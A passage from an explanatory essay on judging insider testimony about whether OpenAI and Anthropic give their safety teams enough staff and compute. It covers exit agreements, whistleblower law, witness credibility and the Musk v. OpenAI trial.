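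Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, quoted Brundage's warning that AI companies have incentives to cut corners and noted that it concerned companies in general, but didn't mention the praise for OpenAI's investment. Meyer also wrote that Brundage had described "increasingly restrictive limits" on publishing. Brundage put it more softly, saying that some limits were reasonable, that he had helped write OpenAI's rules, and that the constraints had become too much for him.

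Readers have reasons to discount the mildness of Brundage's post. He was still an employee when he published it, and Altman and others had commented on a draft. OpenAI had offered him funding, compute credits and early access to models, and he hadn't yet decided whether to accept. He may also have wanted safety-minded people to keep joining, since he wrote that much of the decision-making depends on the people inside. OpenAI was dissolving the team he led, and Meyer speculated that losing its economists to a new chief economist may have finally prompted him to leave.

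Brundage's post is best read as slightly favourable evidence about OpenAI's investment in safety. It deserves little weight because he had reasons to be gentle and named no amounts, but that doesn't make it a complaint about resources. If a harsh letter counts as evidence that the company starves its safety teams, and a mild one as evidence that the writer is holding back, nothing a departing employee writes could count in the company's favour.

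Zarkesh's letter is more useful because it is critical overall. Zarkesh doubted that Anthropic had made the world better off and objected that it had weakened safety policies under competitive pressure, but credited the company with delaying its next large training run and moving "a substantial number" of capabilities researchers to safety work. A critic has little reason to invent a point in the company's favour, so this is fairly good evidence that safety staffing rose, though it doesn't show by how much. By contrast, Benton, who had actually worked on the safety team, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, but he gave no figure for Anthropic or any other company.

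Other well-placed people said little. Aleksander Mądry led OpenAI's Preparedness team until July 2024, when the company moved him to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in 2025 and later wrote on LinkedIn that he was now an intern on a health care team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela was focusing on areas he was excited about. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Mądry and Candela must know a good deal about the staff and testing time the team had, but we can't tell from their quiet moves whether it had enough.

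### If safety staff leave together

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, asked safety-minded staff at AI companies to quit. He argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He granted that insiders have real reasons to stay, including far more information and resources than the public has. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that it lacked time "and people like you".

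In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposed the idea that such employees are obliged to leave. Alexander argued that if governments fail to agree on a global pause, the best remaining hope may be that a leading company spends the last months of its lead on alignment research, for which it would need the best alignment team it could get.

Whichever of them is right, a mass departure would make later testimony harder to interpret. In the invented team of 25, twenty people are unhappy. If all twenty leave and the company replaces them with contented people, the expected number of critics on the team falls from 6.1 to 0.5 a year, even if the company supplies no more chips. Bengio's call could also keep worried people from applying, which would make the new recruits even more contented.

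Suppose instead that the company replaces nobody. The five who remain share the chips that 25 people used, so each has five times as many as before, and complaints about compute may stop. A newspaper could truthfully report that the safety team had shrunk by 80 percent, and an executive that compute per safety researcher had never been higher. To tell whether the company was starving the team, a reader would need to know whether it advertised the empty posts and whether qualified people turned them down.

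Departures after October 2026 are also weaker evidence about resources than earlier ones, because some people may have left well-resourced teams on principle. There is no sign yet of an exodus from Anthropic, and Zarkesh wrote in late November that not many people leave.

### Finding the missing witnesses

To correct for selection, a reporter or auditor can start with a list of everyone on the team at a fixed date, preferably before the trouble started. Author lists on the team's papers give a rough roster, and professional profiles show where people went. The reporter or auditor can then compare the team's departure rate with the rate elsewhere in the company, since any team of 25 loses a few people in most years.

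The roster also shows how much is still unknown. Suppose three of the 25 have said publicly that they had too few chips, two have said they had enough, and twenty have said nothing. The share who think they had too few could be anything from 12 to 92 percent. If the reporter reaches ten of the silent twenty and four report a shortage, the range narrows to between 28 and 68 percent. Choosing those ten at random is best, because the silent members who volunteer to talk may be the angriest.

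Former employees who haven't spoken publicly are worth the most effort to reach, since they no longer depend on the company for a salary and have no public position to defend. Some will decline to talk, perhaps because of a contract they signed on leaving, and the reporter should record a refusal as unknown, not as agreement with either side. Specific questions such as "How often did your team ask for chips and not get them?" are better than "Were you unhappy?", which invites people to settle scores or be polite.

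The best people to compare with the critics are those who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's new job in another city or a return to finish a doctorate. They have less to fear from the company than current employees do, and discontent didn't drive them out. If they describe the same shortages as the critics, selection bias is a poor explanation for the criticism. If they remember having plenty of resources, the reporter should check whether they worked on the same problems as the critics, during the same months, before deciding that the critics exaggerated.

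## Check what the speaker was free to say

A former employee who declines to talk to a reporter may have no complaint, or may have signed a contract that forbids criticizing the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI routinely asked departing staff to sign such a contract. It also forbade them to mention the contract itself, so outsiders could not tell whether their silence meant they had no complaint.

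A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. Companies usually ask for one when an employee leaves and offer money in return, often a few weeks' or months' salary. An employee who wants to stay free to talk can turn the money down. Refusing is much harder if it means losing vested equity, which is shares or rights to shares that the employee has already earned. A short deadline adds pressure by leaving little time to find a lawyer, and a ban on mentioning the agreement hides its effect from everyone else.

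### OpenAI's exit papers

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published by the news site Vox on 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

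Five days later Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. OpenAI's letter to departing employees gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their equity, but in two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed under the pressure.

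One departing employee who didn't sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and who hired a lawyer, received a different threat. Instead of writing that it could cancel his equity, OpenAI wrote that he would be unable to take part in future tender offers. These are occasional share sales that the company arranges, and because OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, they are normally employees' only chance to sell. Permanent exclusion could therefore leave his shares worth little, even if he kept them.

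Kokotajlo also refused to sign when he left in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at stake at nearly $2 million. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, so he may not have lost it permanently. But he expected to lose it when he refused to sign, and said publicly that he had given it up.

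### What Altman said he knew

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources took this as a change of policy. When asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, apologised, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

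The leaked documents made these apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023. Those papers allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its sole discretion, and to choose who could sell in a tender offer. Vox asked how the clauses got there without Altman's knowledge and received no direct answer.

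Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. They show that he approved papers containing the power to take equity back, but chief executives sign many long documents they haven't read closely. In a court declaration reported by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of lying directly to employees about how much he knew. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It is some evidence against Altman's account, but it isn't conclusive.

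Even if Altman knew nothing about the letters and OpenAI never took back a share, departing employees decided what to say after receiving letters that threatened their equity. Readers can therefore interpret a former employee's silence without settling what Altman knew.

### Who was released, and how anyone could tell

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. OpenAI said only that former employees had historically been able to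 sell in tender offers at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

Outsiders could not easily tell whom the release had reached. A forum post from about that time, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. Its list of possible signers included people who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments on them. The post invited anyone free of the agreement to say so, because each statement would make the silence of the rest more informative.

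A reply to the post shows why that inference is risky. OpenAI had released a former employee from the promise not to criticise the company, but the employee noticed that the ban on mentioning the agreement still seemed to be in force, and said nothing publicly until the human resources department gave permission. In some of the emails, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, while in others it lifted only particular clauses. So a former employee who hadn't announced a release by the summer of 2024 may have been free to speak, still bound or unsure.

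### Anthropic's agreements

That summer Anthropic acknowledged that it had used non-disparagement agreements too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, explained the company's position in a forum discussion (McCandlish, in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*), and another founder, Jack Clark, confirmed it was official. Anthropic had put such terms into its severance agreements by default and into some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. It had been removing them since 1 June and promised not to enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic.

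McCandlish also wrote that people who had signed were free to say so, and that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". A forum member, habryka, objected that the agreements had been perfectly clear and had forbidden signers to mention them. Neel Nanda said he had had a "concealed" agreement with Anthropic, which had since released him from it. McCandlish then replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement. The company's first statement had therefore made its old practice sound milder than it was, and outsiders learned this only because people who knew the agreements contradicted the statement.

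Anthropic's agreements still put much less pressure on people than OpenAI's did. Someone who refused to sign one gave up severance pay they hadn't yet received, not equity they had earned over years. The two companies' agreements probably also silenced different people. Employers mostly offer severance to staff they dismiss or lay off, while OpenAI gave its agreements to people who resigned, including over safety. Anthropic's exception for safety concerns should cover a complaint that a safety team lacked staff or chips, but the person complaining must still keep the figures confidential.

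### What a clause does to the number of critics

In the invented team of 25, 30 percent of unhappy members and 2 percent of contented ones criticise the company in public each year. Suppose a non-disparagement clause cuts the rate among unhappy members to 5 percent and leaves the rate among contented ones unchanged. If twenty members are unhappy, we should expect 20 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.02 = 1.1 critics a year. We should expect 1.9 from a team of the same size with no clause and only five unhappy members.

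| Invented team of 25 | Expected critics | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 unhappy, no clause | 1.9 | 11% |
| 20 unhappy, no clause | 6.1 | under 0.1% |
| 5 unhappy, clause | 0.65 | 52% |
| 20 unhappy, clause | 1.1 | 32% |

Without a clause, complete silence is strong evidence that few members are unhappy, because it is more than 150 times as likely from the team with five unhappy members as from the team with twenty. With the clause, it is only 1.6 times as likely, so it hardly helps us tell the teams apart. The clause also cuts the chance of hearing four or more critics from the mostly unhappy team from about 90 percent to about 2 percent, so a reader who waits for that many before worrying will probably miss the problem.

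The drop from 30 to 5 percent is invented, and real clauses may have a smaller effect. A former OpenAI employee who later worked on AI evaluation at METR replied to the forum post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and lawyers later told them the agreement was probably unenforceable. But a clause can deter people even if no court would uphold it, because few people want to test it in court.

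### Silence, praise and dates

How much a statement or a silence is worth as evidence depends on the terms that applied at the time. Jan Leike posted his complaint about compute on 17 May 2024, six days before OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement agreements, so he had either not signed one or decided to take the risk. Some of the people who told Kahn that OpenAI had denied the Superalignment team its promised compute asked for anonymity because they feared losing vested equity. That fear was reasonable, since his article appeared two days before the release. The rest of the team's public silence in those weeks is therefore almost no evidence that they had enough chips.

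Praise needs similar care. When Ilya Sutskever left that May, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". A non-disparagement clause doesn't require anyone to write that, so his statement counts for a little more than silence. But if an agreement allows praise and forbids criticism, readers will see praise from satisfied leavers and no complaints from the rest. General goodwill in a farewell message from that period therefore deserves very little weight. A specific favourable fact, such as a doubled budget, deserves more, because a leaver who only wanted to be polite didn't need to include it.

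OpenAI's old clause poorly explains anything people wrote after they knew it was gone. Miles Brundage published his mild farewell in October 2024, five months after OpenAI said it was removing the clause from its standard papers. He had other reasons to be gentle, but a reader who blames the contract would need evidence that he had signed one with such a clause. Claims about other companies and later years need the same kind of evidence. "They probably made her sign something" is a guess until somebody produces the agreement or the person declines to say whether there is one.

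A reporter can ask the speaker directly, "Have you signed anything that limits what you can say about the company, and are you allowed to tell me if you have?" A clear no makes it easier to interpret what the person says and leaves out. If the person refuses to answer, the reporter still doesn't know whether such a limit exists.

### Why honest complaints can be vague

OpenAI's release of former employees from non-disparagement agreements left ordinary confidentiality in place. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it is based entirely on public facts, while a confidentiality agreement forbids revealing what a person learned at work, even when it flatters the company. Saying "The company is careless about safety" may break only the non-disparagement agreement, if the claim rests on public facts. Saying "My team got all 4,000 chips it asked for" breaks only the confidentiality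 agreement. Confidentiality therefore also keeps contented employees from giving the figures that would clear their company.

People usually sign confidentiality terms when they join, and refusing the exit papers doesn't cancel them. According to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*, the papers Kokotajlo signed when he joined OpenAI still restricted what he could say after he turned down the exit agreement. The former employee at METR thought confidentiality was a bigger obstacle to criticism than non-disparagement, since most criticism worth hearing draws on what the critic saw inside the company. They also named pressures that aren't in any contract. A company can become less willing to work with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends, and many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

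Companies have good reasons to keep compute figures secret. A rival who knows how many chips each team uses can estimate how large the next model will be and which research the company thinks is promising. But the same secrecy rules prevent insiders from sharing the one number that could settle a complaint about safety resources. Leike's "struggling for compute" is roughly what a careful person could write without revealing a figure, though we don't know if that is why he chose those words.

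In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published a joint warning. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying news article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer said one possible reason was that agreements with the company stopped the employees from saying more.

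A confidentiality agreement may well explain why an insider gives no figure, and if it does, the missing figure shouldn't count against them. But the agreement doesn't strengthen a vague complaint, because we still don't have the figure.

It helps to ask whether the missing detail is confidential. An exact share of compute almost certainly is. But there is usually little or no secrecy about when someone worked on a team, whether they handled its chip requests themselves, or whether "safety" in their complaint includes work on current products. Confidentiality is a weaker excuse for being vague about those.

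If a company's contracts forbid a critic to give numbers, its objection that the complaint contains none deserves little weight. The company can publish the figure or let the critic do so. The former employee at METR liked a proposal under which companies would mark certain public statements and staff could anonymously attach public corrections to them. If OpenAI had marked its 20 percent pledge, the Superalignment team could have objected in public without anyone resigning.

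### What the law protects

Four sets of rules could help an insider who wants to report that safety work is short of resources. They were written mainly for reports of danger or lawbreaking, so none of them fits well when the only complaint is that a safety team has too few chips.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom an insider can tell | Is a bare complaint of underfunding covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
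| California's SB 53 | In force | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | No, unless it points to catastrophic danger or a breach of the act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill before the US Congress | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Perhaps, if the shortage leaves a specific danger unaddressed |
| EU whistleblower directive | In force | The employer, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | No, unless it points to a breach of EU law |
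| US securities Rule 21F-17 | In force | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No, unless it points to a securities violation, such as misleading investors |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof. But someone who knows only that a safety team's requests for chips keep going unmet would struggle to connect the shortage to an incident of that size.

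It would be easier to report a company that broke its safety promises than one that made none, however little it spent on safety. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a company stated that 20 percent of its compute went to preventing catastrophic risks, and an employee had records showing 3 percent, the employee could report a possible breach of the act and include the exact figures, because no contract may prevent such a report.

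The special protection for reports of danger covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI expects this to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but notes that a court may have to decide. Other employees can still report breaches of the law under California's general whistleblower rules. Contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models, have neither protection. LawAI also notes that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, a trivial sum for these companies, though a whistleblower can also sue for damages.

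Congress could weaken these protections or add to them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan Senate bill introduced that May, would protect former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and no contract could waive its protections. The bill is still pending, according to Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

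The bill comes closest to covering underfunding itself. It would protect reports of "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI, and giving a safety team too few people to deal with a known danger could be such a failure. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete those words. They argue that the whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, while the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. Under their version, an employee would report the danger itself and cite the shortage of staff or chips as supporting detail.

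A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of listed EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. The EU's AI Office also takes anonymous reports online. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance calls for managers to give the people responsible for this work enough staff, money and computing power. A complaint about resources is therefore easier to present as an alleged breach under EU law than under either American measure. An employee in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but may get little help from European law if the company dismisses them.

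Rule 21F-17 forbids hindering anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule matters when a company seeks money from investors, as Anthropic is doing with its planned share sale. If a company materially misled investors about its safety spending, an employee could give the SEC the true amounts. Gitau and colleagues want a similar ban in the AI bill, so that it would be illegal for a company to discourage a report as well as to punish one.

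Of the four, only the EU directive protects some people who go to the press or the public, mainly when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. An insider who follows the American rules therefore reports to officials, and outsiders may never hear of it. California exempts these reports from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, the state's Attorney General must publish an annual summary, without names, of the reports it has reviewed. This could give the public a first indication of how many AI employees have complained to the state.

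## Judge what the witness knew and what speaking cost

An insider who is legally free to talk can still be mistaken or may be repeating office gossip. If insiders give their own names, readers can look up which jobs they held and when, and judge how much they could have known. Six tests help readers make that judgment.

| Test | What to ask | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Did the speaker see the fact or handle the records, or did somebody tell them? | Assuming that everyone at a company knows its budgets |
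| Closeness in time | How long after the events did they speak? | Using what someone saw in 2023 as evidence about 2026 |
| Precision | Does the claim name a team, a date or an amount that a record could contradict? | Taking strong language for detail |
| Consistency | Does it fit what the speaker said before, and what we already know? | Treating every change of mind as a contradiction |
| Motive | What does the speaker gain if people believe them? | Asking this only about one side |
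| Cost | What did the speaker lose or risk? | Taking courage for accuracy |

The tests apply to each statement separately, because the same researcher may be an excellent source on their own team's supply of chips and a poor one on the company's finances.

### Leike's missing figure

Jan Leike co-led the Superalignment team, so he was well placed to know whether it got the chips it asked for. He also spoke promptly, complaining in May 2024 about the previous few months.

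He was much less precise and gave no figure. He wrote that his team had "sometimes" been "struggling for compute", which would be true even if OpenAI had turned down only a few important requests. A modest claim like this is easier to believe than a dramatic one, but we can conclude less from it.

Goldman and Kahn quoted another part of the same thread, in which Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached "a breaking point". Such a long disagreement gives him a reason to make the company look bad, but it also suggests that he objected inside the company before he did so in public. He ended by urging OpenAI's employees to change its culture and telling them he was counting on them, which would be odd if he only wanted to hurt the company.

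Like any team leader, Leike also had a motive to complain about resources. He had taken on a very hard problem with a four-year deadline, and a shortage of chips would be a good excuse for slow progress. There is no sign that he used it as one, but the motive is worth bearing in mind whenever a team leader complains about budget.

### Whether a rival's job offer matters

Later that month Leike joined Anthropic. In April 2025, when former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, the company's statement mentioned that some of them now worked at Anthropic. Todor Markov, one of them, told Fortune that he had more to lose than to gain by taking part.

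A new employer can influence a witness, who may own shares in the rival and may leave out facts that favour the old company. But a researcher who sincerely believes that OpenAI starves safety work will look for a company that funds it better, and few organisations have enough chips for such research. We would therefore expect Leike to join a rival whether his complaint was accurate or exaggerated, so the move hardly helps us tell which it was.

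People give too much weight to what a witness gave up to speak. Someone who gives up money to speak is probably sincere, because most liars would choose a lie that cost them less. But sincere people are often wrong, and giving up money doesn't mean they know more about the company's budget.

An invented example shows how much a witness's access and motives might matter. Suppose that out of 100 insider claims, 70 are true, 20 are honest mistakes and 10 are lies. If the risks of speaking deter every liar, 70 of the remaining 90 claims are true, or 78 percent. If rivals' money instead doubles the number of lies, 70 of 110 are true, or 64 percent. Now suppose the number of lies stays at 10, but we listen only to people who handled the records themselves, which cuts the mistakes from 20 to 5. Then 70 of 85 claims are true, or 82 percent. Access helps most here because I assumed that most false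 claims are mistakes.

 If most of them were lies, motive and cost would matter more.

### Coxon and the reply from Hubinger

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was costly. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so accusing both companies could cost him more money. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that he also said he was leaving the industry, so he wasn't going to work for a rival. Speaking brought him enormous attention, which some people would count as a reward, but it's hard to doubt that his statement was sincere.

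Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. A pretraining researcher may well know how many chips the next model will get, but wouldn't normally handle a safety team's requests for resources.

Coxon's reported statements include no figures for safety staff or compute, and no example of a safety team that asked for something and didn't get it. The closest they come is an argument, which Stanciuc summarised, that the safety work at both companies is real but inadequate to the pressure it operates under. More staff might help with that, but so might slowing down, and Coxon's main objection was that private companies shouldn't decide alone to build such systems.

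Mills reported that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Citing Coxon as a witness that Anthropic starves its safety teams therefore misuses his statement. The statement is also only weak evidence that Anthropic funds them well, since he spent four months there in a different kind of job.

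Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day, "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Coxon had written that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. The second half of Hubinger's reply shows he was confirming that the belief is genuine, and he is a good witness to what his colleagues believe.

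The two men were talking about slightly different periods. Hubinger's own estimate, a chance above 10 percent, covered the next ten years, while the end of the decade was only about four years away. Hubinger also defended Anthropic as trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that neither company is acting responsibly.

Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence deserves a lot of weight, because he leads work on the problem and the admission could embarrass an employer that is preparing to sell shares. But he wrote that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve it, and Stanciuc made this firmer by saying that it is not on a path to finding a plan. Hubinger doesn't mention staff, chips or testing time in either of his quoted remarks.

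### Robinson's broken culture

David Robinson, who led work on OpenAI's safety reports, quit over safety concerns and said in October 2026 that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). This criticism is not mainly about resources.

Robinson could probably say much more about resources than Coxon, because somebody who prepares safety reports is likely to know which tests were complete when a report was due and which ones the testers had to shorten. A reporter could ask him to name one release for which the testers ran out of time, and to say whether more people or chips would have helped. Without such an example, his remark is good evidence that a well-placed employee lost confidence in OpenAI, but weak evidence about what it spends on safety.

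### Campbell's testimony under oath

Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 and testified in May 2026 in Musk's suit against the company. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. Witnesses at a trial face penalties for lying, and the other side's lawyers can question them. But Musk's lawyers called Campbell, presumably because they expected her to help their case.

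Under questioning by Musk's side, she described a company that had moved from research towards products. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her testimony that people commonly talked about AGI and safety when she arrived. OpenAI had two long-term safety teams at the time and later eliminated both. About half of her team, AGI Readiness, left rather than take other jobs in the company, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She testified that it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without that kind of work.

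This is evidence about staff, and Campbell had direct knowledge of her own team. It would be more useful if we knew the team's size, since losing three people from a team of six is a much smaller loss than losing twenty from a team of forty. She wasn't on the Superalignment team, so she couldn't know from her own work how well the company had supplied it.

Campbell also said that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said the model itself was not a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents. Her complaint is about a skipped procedure and resembles one that Daniel Kokotajlo made in 2024, though Microsoft denied his account. Campbell and Kokotajlo count as two witnesses only if each learned of what they described independently, and both may have heard the same account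 at work.

In cross-examination, Campbell was asked whether AI development needs massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products do, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). According to TechCrunch, she also acknowledged that building AGI probably required significant funding, and added that building superintelligence without the right safety measures wouldn't fit the mission of the organisation she had joined. These answers concern how much compute and money OpenAI needs in total, so they aren't evidence of how much its safety teams received.

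After the board fired Altman in November 2023, Campbell signed a letter calling for his return, which made her seem inconsistent. She told the jury she had feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Her explanation is plausible, but she gave it two and a half years later. A message from that week giving the same reason would be better evidence.

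OpenAI's lawyers also got her to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This helps her credibility, because it was awkward for a witness whom Musk's lawyers had called. But her opinion is weak evidence about xAI, as she suggested by calling it speculative.

Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, had trouble taking Campbell seriously and asked why she was there, since she wasn't an executive or a board member and hadn't witnessed any decision about Musk's donations. That is a reasonable objection to her as a witness in Musk's case, but not a good reason to ignore her on safety staffing, because a member of a safety team can see things about staffing that a board member can't.

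### Telling a witness's error from a reporter's

According to The Mendocino Voice, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve both her team and the Superalignment team. But OpenAI had already dissolved the Superalignment team by 17 May 2024, when Goldman and Kahn mentioned the closure in an article. Someone who wanted to discredit Campbell could ask why anyone should trust her memory if she misdated such a well-known event by half a year.

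The late 2024 date appears in the reporter's summary and not in a quotation, so the mistake may not be Campbell's. Two other accounts of the same day in court don't repeat it. TechCrunch wrote that the Superalignment team closed "in the same time period" as hers, and Business Insider gave no date. If several reporters had each quoted Campbell as saying late 2024, the mistake would probably be hers.

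The Piedmont Exedra printed the late-2024 version, but its article is nearly identical to The Mendocino Voice's, so it doesn't count as separate confirmation. The two copies also differ on whether a lawyer named Randall Jackson works for OpenAI or Microsoft. No witness could have caused that difference, so somebody made at least one mistake while writing or editing the article.

Most likely, Campbell talked about the two closures together and the reporter gave them one date. The court transcript would show which dates she gave. If she did give the wrong month, she would be a slightly less reliable source on dates, but that wouldn't make her wrong about OpenAI closing her own team.

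Headlines can also mislead readers about what an insider saw. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says that Coxon quit in alarm at what he saw in three years "at the lab", meaning Anthropic, but the article says he spent those years at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader who saw only the headline might accuse Coxon of exaggerating, or credit him with far more knowledge of Anthropic than he claimed to have.

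### The witnesses who defended OpenAI

Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified in court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI and that, in his experience, the company had not put profit over safety (KTVU's *Live updates*). The teams he listed included those working on guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, and the written rules for how models should behave (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

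Kolter's figure is more precise than most of what the critics have said, and a board member can ask for staff lists. But it combines people doing long-term research with people working on current products. Leike's figures from 2023 came to at least 120 people across both kinds of work, so the total may have grown by as much as two-thirds if the two counts cover the same jobs. These figures don't show whether safety's share of the company grew, or how many of the 200 work on the problems Leike's team studied. Kolter also joined the board after that team closed, so he didn't see firsthand as a board member how many chips it received.

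Defenders have motives too. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" in 2018 when he objected that racing to build AGI was unsafe. Musk's lawyer then asked about Achiam's stake in OpenAI, which he said was worth more than $50 million. His account of the meeting may be accurate, but readers who discount Leike's claims because he went to work for Anthropic should discount Achiam's at least as much.

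Musk's side paid another witness, the law professor David Schizer, $1,500 an hour. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that certain events had happened and to say whether they fitted normal practice for nonprofits. He said they didn't, but his opinion isn't evidence that the events happened.

### What the verdict decided

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding on timing (WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint (Fortune, 2026).

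William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, denied that the company had won on a technicality and called the decision "a substantive one" (*Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). He meant that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Even if Savitt was right, Musk's conduct is not evidence about OpenAI's safety budget.

A decision on the merits wouldn't have settled the matter either. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Those claims could be true or false regardless of whether OpenAI gave its safety teams enough money and chips. The judge had told the parties that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to Fortune (2026).

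She had also said, in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), that the trial came down to whom the jurors believed. The jurors decided the case on timing, so we don't know whether they believed Campbell or Kolter about safety. A court deciding whether OpenAI underfunded the Superalignment team would need the team's requests for chips and the company's records of what it supplied. Neither of Musk's claims depended on that evidence.

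## Read leaked internal documents: the Facebook case

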